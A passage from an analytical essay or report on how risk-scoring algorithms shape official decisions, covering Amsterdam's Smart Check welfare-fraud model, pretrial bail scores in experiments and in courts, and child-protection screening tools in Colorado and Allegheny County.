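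The bias reversed in the pilot. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low for real applications because the training data contained so many cases that warranted investigation. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

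Accounts differ on whether the model was effective. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, it appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a case worth investigating barely changed. It also notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model's results with unaided screening from the same months.

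Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. Its manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city council agreed with Groot Wassink in April 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whether to score applicants at all

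De Koning thought the project depended on whether the model was fair, and that a test could answer that. He joined after the correction and took its results as permission to continue. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, against women and Dutch nationals, and nobody could say which was worse without a baseline from those months.

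The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, thought the department should not be scoring applicants at all. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It objected that the model used year of birth and other discriminatory variables, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers partly met the first objection by removing age and some other variables, then continued the project.

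Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the city's careful procedures had missed the point. He warned that correcting the model for nationality could leave it unfair to migrant women, and that fixing that could leave it unfair to migrant women in particular postcodes. In November 2023 he formally advised the city to stop, because it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

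The alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, objects that nobody ever can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. She is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, one of the bodies that approved the project. Still, her point also applies to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured and continued to tolerate.

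The Participation Council may not have spoken for most recipients. Applicants could refuse to let Smart Check process their data, and Çapkurt reports that none did. They may have had no objection, or they may have worried that refusing would look suspicious.

Surveys in other countries suggest that officials should not try to guess claimants' views. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 987 people in the United States and 1,462 in the United Kingdom whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide benefit claims. In the American survey, the program cut the normal eight-week wait by one to six weeks but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. People answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). A randomly chosen half answered for themselves. In the other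 half, claimants predicted how non-claimants would answer, and non-claimants predicted how claimants would.

On average, Americans accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons about 5. In both countries, claimants' willingness to accept the program was about 6 points lower on the scale than non-claimants'. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the British participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. In the UK, where nearly half the sample were claimants, claimants' predictions about non-claimants were close to correct. Telling participants about a right of appeal did not change their preferences. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), the published study grew to three surveys with more than 3,200 participants.

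A 6-point gap is modest, and the choices were hypothetical. Smart Check also worked differently, since it sent applications to investigators and didn't promise anyone a faster decision. But the results weaken the idea that a well-meaning team can imagine what recipients want. In the British survey, non-claimants who had received other benefits, or who knew current claimants, did not seem to predict claimants' preferences any better.

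### Did the project change its builders?

Smart Check strongly supports premise 1. The team decided which errors to equalise, which groups to check and how high a score should trigger an investigation, and each decision gave some people's interests more weight than others'.

Premise 2 has much less support. From the start, the city said it aimed to investigate fewer people and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Bodaar worried that officials had "wrongly harassed people", and the choice of false positive share follows naturally from that worry. The developers seem to have put values they already held into the model.

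There are hints that the project narrowed the developers' attention. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children, although the old Fraud Scorecard had used parenthood as a risk factor. The team also responded to the Participation Council's broad objection by deleting variables, a technical answer of the sort most fairness toolkits encourage. But the team may have thought of fairness this way before it wrote any code. To show a change, someone would have had to record the developers' views in 2019 and again in 2023. Bodaar did change his mind and now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, which is not the change the argument would lead us to expect.

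The cancellation counts against premise 4. The builders reported that the model had failed the kind of test it had passed before, and de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. If the tool had changed its builders' standard, they might have excused the pilot's results or switched to a measure that made the model look better.

Several arrangements made that possible. The team had chosen its fairness measure before the pilot and knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It tested the corrected model on new applicants to see whether the correction worked beyond the old data. The city also let outsiders test the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how city officials ran the reporters' tests on confidential records and returned the totals. This happened after the pilot, so it cannot explain the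 alderman's decision.

Most importantly, the developers didn't make the final decision. They wanted another year, but the alderman, who had not built the model and answered to an elected council, refused. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. So he may have acted partly to protect himself, like the judge who detains a defendant to avoid having to explain a release. Whatever his motive, he stopped Smart Check by applying a standard that came from outside the team. Stopping was also easy at that point, because the pilot had lasted only a few months and the city could go straight back to relying on its caseworkers.

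## Pretrial risk scores in an experiment and in court

Court records, like the evidence from Amsterdam, don't show what the people involved were thinking. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to learn this through an experiment in which members of the public played the part of the official.

### Two steps in a decision

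Earlier experiments had only compared decisions made with and without a score. Green and Chen describe one in which 83 law students sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Students who saw a risk score gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, 340 judges did a similar exercise, and the score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

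Both experiments looked only at decisions, so neither could separate belief from decision weight.

Green and Chen therefore split the decision into two steps, estimating the risk and then weighing it against other aims. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the first step and does not change the second. If they are right, two defendants with the same perceived risk should have the same chance of detention, whether or not the official saw a score.

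A simple formula shows what the test looks for. Let *r* be the perceived risk, from 0 to 1, and let the chance of detention be

P(detain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × *r*)))

The number *a* sets the official's general readiness to detain, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of detention rises with risk. If *a* is −3, *b* is 5 and *r* is 0.4, the sum in the inner brackets is −1 and the chance of detention is 27 per cent. The table uses invented numbers to compare that official with two others.

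| Official | *a* | *b* | Detention at risk 0.4 | Detention at risk 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no score | −3 | 5 | 27% | 50% |
| Sees a score and becomes more sensitive to risk | −3.5 | 6 | 25% | 52.5% |
| Sees a score and becomes more risk-averse throughout | −2.5 | 5 | 38% | 62% |

All three officials have the same beliefs about the defendants but weigh those beliefs differently. With 100 defendants at each level of risk, the first official detains about 77 people, the second about 78 and the third about 100. A court that tracked only the number of people in jail would notice that the third official differs from the first but miss that the second does too.

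### How the experiment worked

Green and Chen first built two scoring models. They trained one on 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They trained the other on 45,218 home-improvement loans from Lending Club, a company that arranges loans between individuals, to predict default. Governments also make home-improvement loans, partly to help people on low incomes whom banks turn away, so a loan officer must weigh the risk of default against the good the loan would do. Green and Chen knew of no government that used a score for these decisions.

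Neither model was especially accurate, but both were about as accurate as tools in real use. The pretrial model would rank a defendant who went on to miss court or be arrested as riskier than one who did neither about 67 per cent of the time.

Green and Chen recruited participants in May 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed people who failed comprehension or attention checks, 2,140 remained, 1,040 in the pretrial setting and 1,100 in the loans setting. Everyone read short profiles of defendants or loan applicants. Half also saw the model's score, a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommendation.

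Perceived risk was hard to measure because asking people for both an estimate and a decision would make them think about risk, including those who saw no score. Green and Chen therefore gave the two tasks to different people. A quarter of the participants estimated the risk for 40 profiles each, and the rest made decisions on 30 profiles each.

They then used the first group's estimates as a substitute for the second group's beliefs. Suppose people in the first group put a defendant's risk at 45 per cent on average when they saw his profile without a score, and at 35 per cent when they saw it with the score. Green and Chen would assign a perceived risk of 45 per cent to everyone in the second group who decided his case without the score, and 35 per cent to those who had the score. Each average came from about 18 people. Individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage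 points, so the average could be far from what a particular decision-maker believed.

Finally, they fitted curves like the one in the formula, allowing for differences between participants, between profiles and between early and late decisions. The regression had one term for perceived risk, one for whether the participant saw a score, and one for the two combined. If the score changed only beliefs, the last two terms should be close to zero, because the same curve would describe both groups. A positive second term would mean people had become more risk-averse at every level of perceived risk, and a positive third term would mean they had become more sensitive to increases in risk.

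### What the scores changed

The scores improved predictions. In the pretrial setting, average perceived risk fell slightly, from 40.6 to 38.9 per cent. In the loans setting, it fell from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, much closer to the actual default rate of about 15 per cent among the applicants in the profiles.

But the scores also changed the curves. These are the chances of a harsh decision at the same perceived risk, according to Green and Chen's fitted model:

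| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% | 15% | 31% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 36% | 62% |

The pretrial participants became more sensitive to risk, like the second official in the invented example. Those who saw a score detained fewer of the defendants they judged to be below about 42 per cent risk and more of those above it. The loans participants became more risk-averse at every level, like the third official. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people may already think of bail as a question about risk, so the score amplified an existing habit. In the loans setting, it may have introduced a new worry.

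### What 1.9 and 8.3 per cent measure

Green and Chen report in their abstract that the change in weighing increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent and reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. Both figures are percentage-point differences between two simulations, in which they applied their fitted models to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other loan applicants. In one simulation, the score changed both beliefs and weighing, as it had in the experiment. In the other, it changed only beliefs, as supporters of scores expect.

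In the pretrial simulations, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 percentage points when the score changed only beliefs and 7.5 points when it also changed weighing. The change in weighing reduced detention for both groups, but the gap grew because detention fell more for white defendants (4.9 points) than for Black defendants (3.0 points).

The participants' actual decisions followed the same pattern. Those who saw the score detained 42.1 per cent of defendants, compared with 44.5 per cent for those who didn't. Green and Chen report that the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, but the averages they give for each group imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6.

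The loans figure needs even more care:

| Simulated loan decisions | Refused |
|---|---|
| No score | 22.2% |
| Score changes only beliefs | 14.9% |
| Score changes beliefs and weighing | 23.2% |

The 8.3 figure is the difference between the last two rows. The score increased refusals by only 1 point compared with having no score. With the score, people became much less worried about default, which should have led them to approve more loans, but they still refused about as many. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a score would cut lending by 8 per cent from its present level.

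Participants did not seem to notice any change in how they weighed risk. Afterwards, those who had seen a score supported basing decisions on risk slightly less than those who hadn't. Green and Chen also asked the participants who had made decisions to divide 100 points among four aims that a judge or loan officer might have. In the pretrial setting, people gave the defendant's freedom an average of about 26 points without a score and 27 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other aims differed clearly either.

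If the score did change these people's decision weights, it did not change the values they reported, so an agency that surveyed its staff about their priorities would have missed the change. But we would also expect these survey answers if the weights had never changed and the experiment had measured something else.

### Other explanations for the two curves

The loans result depends on the assumption that participants who made decisions had the same beliefs as those who made predictions. Participants who made predictions could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, which gave them a reason to take the score seriously, while those who made decisions earned a flat $3. If the decision-makers had mostly ignored the score, their perceived risk would have stayed near 38 per cent. They would then have refused about as many loans as before, which is what happened, even if none of them had changed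 how they weighed risk.

Green and Chen reject this explanation. The score lowered perceived risk for 92 per cent of applicants, yet nearly half of those applicants became more likely to be refused. They find it implausible that the same score reduced one group's estimates and increased the other's. However, if the score had no effect on decisions, chance alone would raise the refusal rate for about half the applicants and lower it for the rest. There is a better argument against the explanation: applicants whose perceived risk fell furthest tended to do better in the decisions, so the decision-makers cannot have ignored the score altogether. They may still have discounted it, in which case the real change in weighing was smaller than the estimate.

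The pretrial result has a different weakness. Seeing a score hardly changed how much worse participants considered a new crime than a needless detention, and a judge's threshold for detention depends on that judgment. In the fitted curves, participants without a score were as likely to detain as to release a defendant when they put his risk at about 46 per cent. With a score, that threshold was about 45 per cent. The score did change how consistently participants detained people above the threshold and released people below it.

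A score could do this by bringing people's estimates closer together. For example, ten participants might all detain anyone whose risk they put above 45 per cent. Without a score, their estimates for one defendant range from 10 to 80 per cent and average 40, and four of the ten detain him. With a score, all ten estimates fall between 35 and 44 per cent and still average 40, so nobody detains him. The curve through the averages is now steeper, although no participant has changed their threshold.

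Green and Chen also consider whether the score made people more confident in their estimates. They report that participants' stated confidence didn't rise, and argue that greater confidence can't explain the loans result. They add that the practical effect would be the same, because perceived risk would still determine the decision in more cases. That last point is a good answer for a court that wants to know how a score will affect its jail population, but it is weaker evidence that the score changed anyone's values.

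On the loans curves, the tipping point does fall substantially, from just under 70 per cent to about 53. That is roughly the fall that would result if participants had come to consider a default twice as bad as before, relative to a needless refusal. The experiment's best evidence that decision weights changed therefore comes from loans, the setting where the assumption about perceived risk is most open to doubt. A repeat of the experiment could pay both groups for accuracy, or ask the decision-makers for their estimates after their last decision, when the question could no longer influence their choices.

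### From online participants to judges

The most common objection is that the participants were lay people who spent about 19 minutes reviewing profiles. Green and Chen accept that judges and loan officers may behave differently. They cite fieldwork in which judges resisted risk scores because they didn't want a tool to replace or monitor them, a concern online participants don't have.

They reply that professionals share many of the public's biases. In earlier research, the wording of a choice swayed judges much as it sways other people, and finance professionals were in some respects more easily influenced than the public. They also point to their own previous experiments, whose results resembled what other researchers had seen in courts. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked 554 online participants to estimate defendants' risk. When the score was higher than people's unaided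 estimates, it pulled their estimates up about 26 per cent more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Researchers found a similar pattern among judges in Broward County, Florida, who penalised Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category.

These parallels show that lay experiments can warn of some biases before an agency uses a tool on real people, which is how Green and Chen propose using them. The parallels provide less support for the claim about weights. Someone who has never set bail probably has no settled view of how much a month of liberty is worth, and a number on the screen could easily shift an opinion formed minutes earlier. A judge who has held thousands of hearings has habits that may be much harder to change. The experiment also ended after 30 decisions, so it can't show whether participants would have kept their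 new weights once the score was removed.

The 2019 experiments bear more directly on the fourth step of the argument, about oversight that relies on users' judgement. In *Disparate Interactions*, participants' opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to its actual accuracy and fairness. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then varied how people received the score and what they had to do with it. Almost every version improved predictions, but participants could not judge the score's performance or their own in any of them. So a user's opinion may be a poor guide to a tool's quality even if the tool has not changed the user.

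### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

Kentucky has calculated pretrial risk scores since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version that took effect in March 2011 gave defendants points for facts such as earlier missed court dates. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011 a new state policy required judges to consider the score. It also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the sum a defendant must otherwise put up to leave jail.

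Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores (The Intercept, 2020). By early 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept. Even at its highest, the release rate was far below what the policy called for. Green and Chen, summarising the same study, put the rate at 35 per cent, although the tool recommended release without money bail for 90 per cent of defendants.

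The early increase looks a little like the experiment's result, in which people who saw a score released more low-risk defendants. But Kentucky's judges were also responding to an explicit recommendation and a new state policy, and most of them already had the scores. The later decline is evidence against a lasting change in how judges weighed risk, because the effect should have held steady or grown if several years of reading scores had changed their standards. The judges seem to have had fairly stable views about bail that the reform changed only temporarily.

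Virginia's experience was similar. It piloted a risk assessment tool for sentencing in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002, hoping, like Kentucky, to reduce the number of people behind bars. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the two states and stressed that a tool's effects depend on how judges use it. *Roadblock to Reform*, the American Constitution Society's published summary of their findings, reports that many judges ignored the recommendations. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, consider whether a shortage of treatment programmes partly explains this, since a judge can't easily divert someone to a programme that has no places.

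Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later published a full study of Virginia sentencing, which found that judges tended to depart from the tool by being lenient with young defendants. The tool counted youth only as a source of risk, and it gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often. The judges went on treating youth as a reason to blame a person less, which is almost the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

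Green and Chen report that judges in places across the United States have disproportionately overridden recommendations to release defendants, which led to far more detention than reformers expected. Judges who ignored the scores would depart from them in both directions, so this pattern suggests that these judges give more weight to safety than the tool's designers did, or that they fear blame for a release that goes wrong.

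### Recommendations as cover

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to test the role of blame. A prediction estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested. A recommendation adds what the judge should do, and somebody has to choose the level of risk at which that advice changes. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see predictions but received no recommendations. Albright reasoned that if recommendations matter only because they inform judges about risk, introducing them should have had no effect. If they matter because they shift blame, judges should have become more lenient in the cases where the state now advised leniency.

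Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which gained a lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Suppose release without money bail rose from 30 to 47 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 12 per cent in the second. The 2-point rise presumably reflects other changes in the courts, so the remaining 15 points of the first group's rise are attributed to the recommendation, a 50 per cent increase on the original 30. Her actual estimate was also about 50 per cent. She then looked only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, who differed little except in the advice that came with their scores, and found an increase of around 40 per cent.

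Part of this increase could have come from the scores, because the policy also required judges to consider them and some may not have done so before. To estimate how often judges had already used the scores, Albright looked at decisions near the line between low and moderate risk. The label changes at that line but the recommendation does not, so a jump in judges' decisions there shows that they are using the label. By comparing the jump before and after the policy, she estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient decisions near the line where the recommendation changes to the recommendation alone.

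She also checked cases where people were charged with minor offences and had no risk factors. The score added no information in these cases, because any judge could see that the defendants were low risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Suppose a judge thinks one new crime is three times as bad as one needless detention, and her fear of a public outcry raises the ratio to four. She then detains anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. If a recommendation to release removes the fear, the ratio returns to three and her threshold rises to 25 per cent. She now releases a defendant with a risk of 22 per cent, although her beliefs and values have not changed.

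The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Judges may have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state and obeyed it out of respect for the law. Albright also cites a theoretical paper by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess in which a recommendation can directly alter a decision-maker's preferences, which would be a change in decision weight. The effect doesn't require machine learning, either. She describes an earlier study of sentencing guidelines in which recommendations that officials had miscalculated still changed the sentences judges imposed.

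Other evidence fits the idea of cover. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and how often defendants missed court or committed crimes changed little. A judge's values are unlikely to change a few weeks before an election and then change back, but ignoring a warning is politically riskier during those weeks.

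Albright notes that releases fell by 50 per cent when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped its risk tool from recommending release. The agency changed the underlying predictions at the same time, so the loss of the recommendation may not account for the whole fall. Still, if officers had come to value release more highly because of the advice, some of that leniency should have remained after the agency removed it.

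Lenient recommendations don't seem to give judges equal cover for every defendant. In slides on an earlier version of her study, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Accounts differ on how the tool affected racial disparities in Kentucky overall. In 2019 Green and Chen summarised Stevenson's study as finding no effect, whereas the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the tool increased them. If judges make more exceptions for one group than for another, they can widen a racial gap even when the recommendation treats both groups identically and each judge weighs risk as before.

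### A randomised trial with a real judge

The court studies so far compare periods, places or groups of defendants, so other changes could explain part of what they found. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors and is used in more than 40 American counties. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the assessment. On average, it made little difference to the judge's decisions. There was weak evidence that it led to stricter decisions for men with high scores and more lenient ones for women.

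The average result fits a judge who mostly ignored the score, or one who would have reached the same view from the file. It is evidence against the claim that seeing a score makes a judge markedly harsher in that case. But the trial could easily have missed the slower change described in the four-step argument, because the same judge decided cases with and without the score, often on the same day. If the judge had gradually come to think about bail mainly in terms of risk after reading many scores, that habit would have carried over to the cases without a score, and the two sets of decisions would still have looked alike. To detect such a change, researchers would have to give scores to some judges and withhold them from others for years, and ask both groups how risky they thought each defendant was.

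## Risk scores in child-protection screening

Some American child-protection agencies discuss each case in a team, and researchers have recorded or read those discussions. The discussions show what officials do with a score more directly than bail decisions do, because bail judges usually decide alone and say little about their reasons.

### What the score predicts

When a teacher, doctor or relative reports that a child may be in danger, the county agency must decide whether to assign the report to an investigator or screen it out. A screened-out family often never learns that anyone reported it. A wrong decision can leave a child with an abuser, or send an investigator into the home of parents who did nothing wrong. Agencies can't visit every reported family, and many have looked for help choosing which ones to investigate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American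 Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

Most of the research comes from three counties. Their tools all give a score from 1 to 20, but staff use them differently:

| | Douglas County, Colorado | A large Colorado county | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal from home within two years | Removal from home within two years | Removal from home, or another report |
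| Who decides | A team, by consensus | A team of about six, unanimously | A call worker |
| When staff consult the score | After reaching an initial view | After hearing the report, before deliberating | While reviewing the report |
| Effect of a very high score | No required action | No required action | A supervisor must approve screening out |

To set the scores, developers rank children by predicted risk and divide them into 20 bands. A score of 20 puts a child in the riskiest band, but it doesn't mean that removal is likely. In the large Colorado county, the predicted chance of removal was 14 per cent for a child with a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a child with a score of 20.

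Removal is also a poor stand-in for maltreatment. Some abused children stay at home because nobody discovers the abuse or because the abuser moves out. The agency itself decides which children to remove, and *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites research in which a caseworker's opinion of risk sometimes explained most of the variation in which children were removed. A model trained on removals therefore partly learns what earlier caseworkers thought of families.

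The two Colorado models also use no information from the current report. Suppose a girl whose family has no history with the agency tells a teacher that a relative sexually abused her, and a neighbour complains that a boy whose family has a dozen earlier reports plays outside too late. The girl might score 2 and the boy 19. Yet the law requires an investigation of the girl's case, while the boy's may not count as neglect. The large county trained its workers on examples like this so that they wouldn't decide by score alone.

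### What Douglas County's teams said about the scores

Douglas County's risk model used 460 predictors, mostly drawn from families' past contact with child protection and public benefits. As part of a larger trial, the county randomly assigned its screening teams to see the model's score or work without it. It also videotaped some of the teams' meetings soon after introducing the tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed the 41 usable recordings, which covered 207 reports, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

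Teams reviewed the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed the case. Teams with access to the score looked it up only after they had reached an initial view. Each case took about 12 minutes on average.

When the score matched the team's view, workers said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a worker questioning it. Mid-range scores frustrated people who had to make a yes-or-no decision. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also displayed the predicted chance of removal at each score, but workers discussed only the score.

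Teams discussed a case more when the score contradicted their judgment, mostly to work out what was wrong with the score. Workers said the tool gave too much weight to old problems and couldn't detect recent changes, such as a divorce or a parent stopping medication. In one case of suspected neglect, a team screened out a boy with a score of 19. A worker argued that the score didn't reflect nuances in the parenting, since nobody had reported that the boy was malnourished and he had soap to wash with. Another team guessed that alcohol had inflated a family's score, although according to the report the parents had been sober for two weeks.

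Some of these criticisms were sound, because the model did ignore the current report, but others were guesses. Although workers had received three hours of training, some admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records went into the score. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise it, but the model didn't use criminal records.

Selective adherence means following a system's advice more readily when it matches what one already believes. A risk score that agrees with a screening team's decision can't change it, but may make the team more confident. If workers remember the scores that confirmed their views and explain away the rest, they could come to trust both the tool and their own judgment more than they should.

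Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both cases workers reconsidered evidence they already had. In the first, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open report to investigate the two together.

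The figure of two is hard to interpret because only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the score, and the paper doesn't report how many. Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association. But their estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, a score ten points higher could go with odds of an investigation up to about 80 per cent higher.

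The larger trial (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman 2025, *Algorithms and Decision-making*) compared teams with and without the score. Eiermann and colleagues, summarising the result, write that workers with the score became slightly more likely to assign high-risk reports, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that workers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly.

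That could be a change in decision weight, the effect Green and Chen tested for, but nobody recorded how risky the workers thought each child was, so a high score may simply have raised their estimates. It may also have made screening out harder to defend. One recorded team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a case "because of the score". An elected judge who ignores a warning is in a similar position.

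### A trial in which injuries fell

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that risk scores can benefit children even if workers mostly explain them away. Their trial, in a large Colorado county they don't name, ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. They randomised households, so that a family reported several times stayed in the same group, and workers could see scores for only one group. Using the scores was voluntary, but the teams' notes show that they looked them up at least 73 per cent of the time when they were available.

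Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records across the state. Children reported in the trial's first year later averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries in the group without scores and 0.15 in the group with scores. The second figure is 29 per cent lower, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent. Visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a clear difference.

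The researchers decided to focus on first-year reports after registering their study plan, though they say the main results also hold for the full sample. Two academics who work on such tools led the research programme that included the trial, and the team of one of them built this model. The hospital records came from outside the agency, so neither the developers nor the screening teams controlled the outcome data.

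Workers investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score, but they chose different children when they had it. They didn't get better results by following the score, since having it did not lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children whom teams chose for investigation when they had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they didn't. Children whom teams screened out with the score also came to less harm afterwards than those screened out without it.

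To find out why, Grimon and Mills searched the notes teams wrote during their discussions. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The researchers think the score summarised the family's past, which freed workers to ask what had changed and who was looking after the child. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

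This is weak evidence of a change in attention. Grimon and Mills hadn't planned to analyse the notes, and they grouped words according to their theory of how the score might help only after two more open-ended searches of the text had found nothing. A difference as large as the one for siblings and custody would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the score had no effect. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to look at the family's history.

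Still, the trial suggests that a tool's proxy does not inevitably replace its users' real aim. The model predicted removals, yet injuries fell and removals did not. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers may have chosen children partly by how much an investigation would help them, rather than by how badly things were likely to go. The tutoring exercise for developers left out this distinction, but the workers in the trial seem to have made it themselves.

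The trial also appears to have helped Black children. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

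The two Colorado counties used the score at different points in the discussion, which may help explain why it seems to have mattered more in one than in the other. Douglas County's teams saw the score after they had committed to a view, so they could argue against a score that contradicted it. In the other, a large county, a worker read out the score before the team deliberated, when it could still prompt a question. But the counties also differed in their models, their staff and the outcomes researchers measured. Randomly varying when teams see the score within one county would show whether timing matters.

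### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its risk-scoring tool in August 2016. Two models score each child in a report, one for the risk of removal from home and one for the risk of another report. Call workers see the highest of these scores. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the system adds a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

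The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the models wrong information, often a zero in place of the real value. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to test whether workers followed scores blindly. Researchers could not have set up this test deliberately, because no ethics board would let them show false scores to people deciding real cases of suspected abuse.

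The workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they assigned about 30 per cent for investigation when the score was correct or too high, and almost 60 per cent when it was too low. Investigations in the too-low group were also more often justified, since more than half led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The workers had heard the call or read its details, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's records.

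Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a more cautious reanalysis with nearly the same title, point out that the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been riskier in ways that any worker could see from the call. The workers still deserve credit for noticing, but the comparison can't show how they would have handled identical families with different scores.

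The reanalysis also found a hint of automation bias. In 41 cases, the system showed a flag by mistake. Workers assigned these reports for investigation more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few cases. A worker who doesn't believe a flag might also assign the report because that is easier than asking a supervisor.

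The studies of race in Allegheny are easy to misread. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The figures from Fogliato and colleagues allow a comparison with what workers did before the tool existed:

| Share of reports assigned for investigation | With a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
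|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating the highest scores | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

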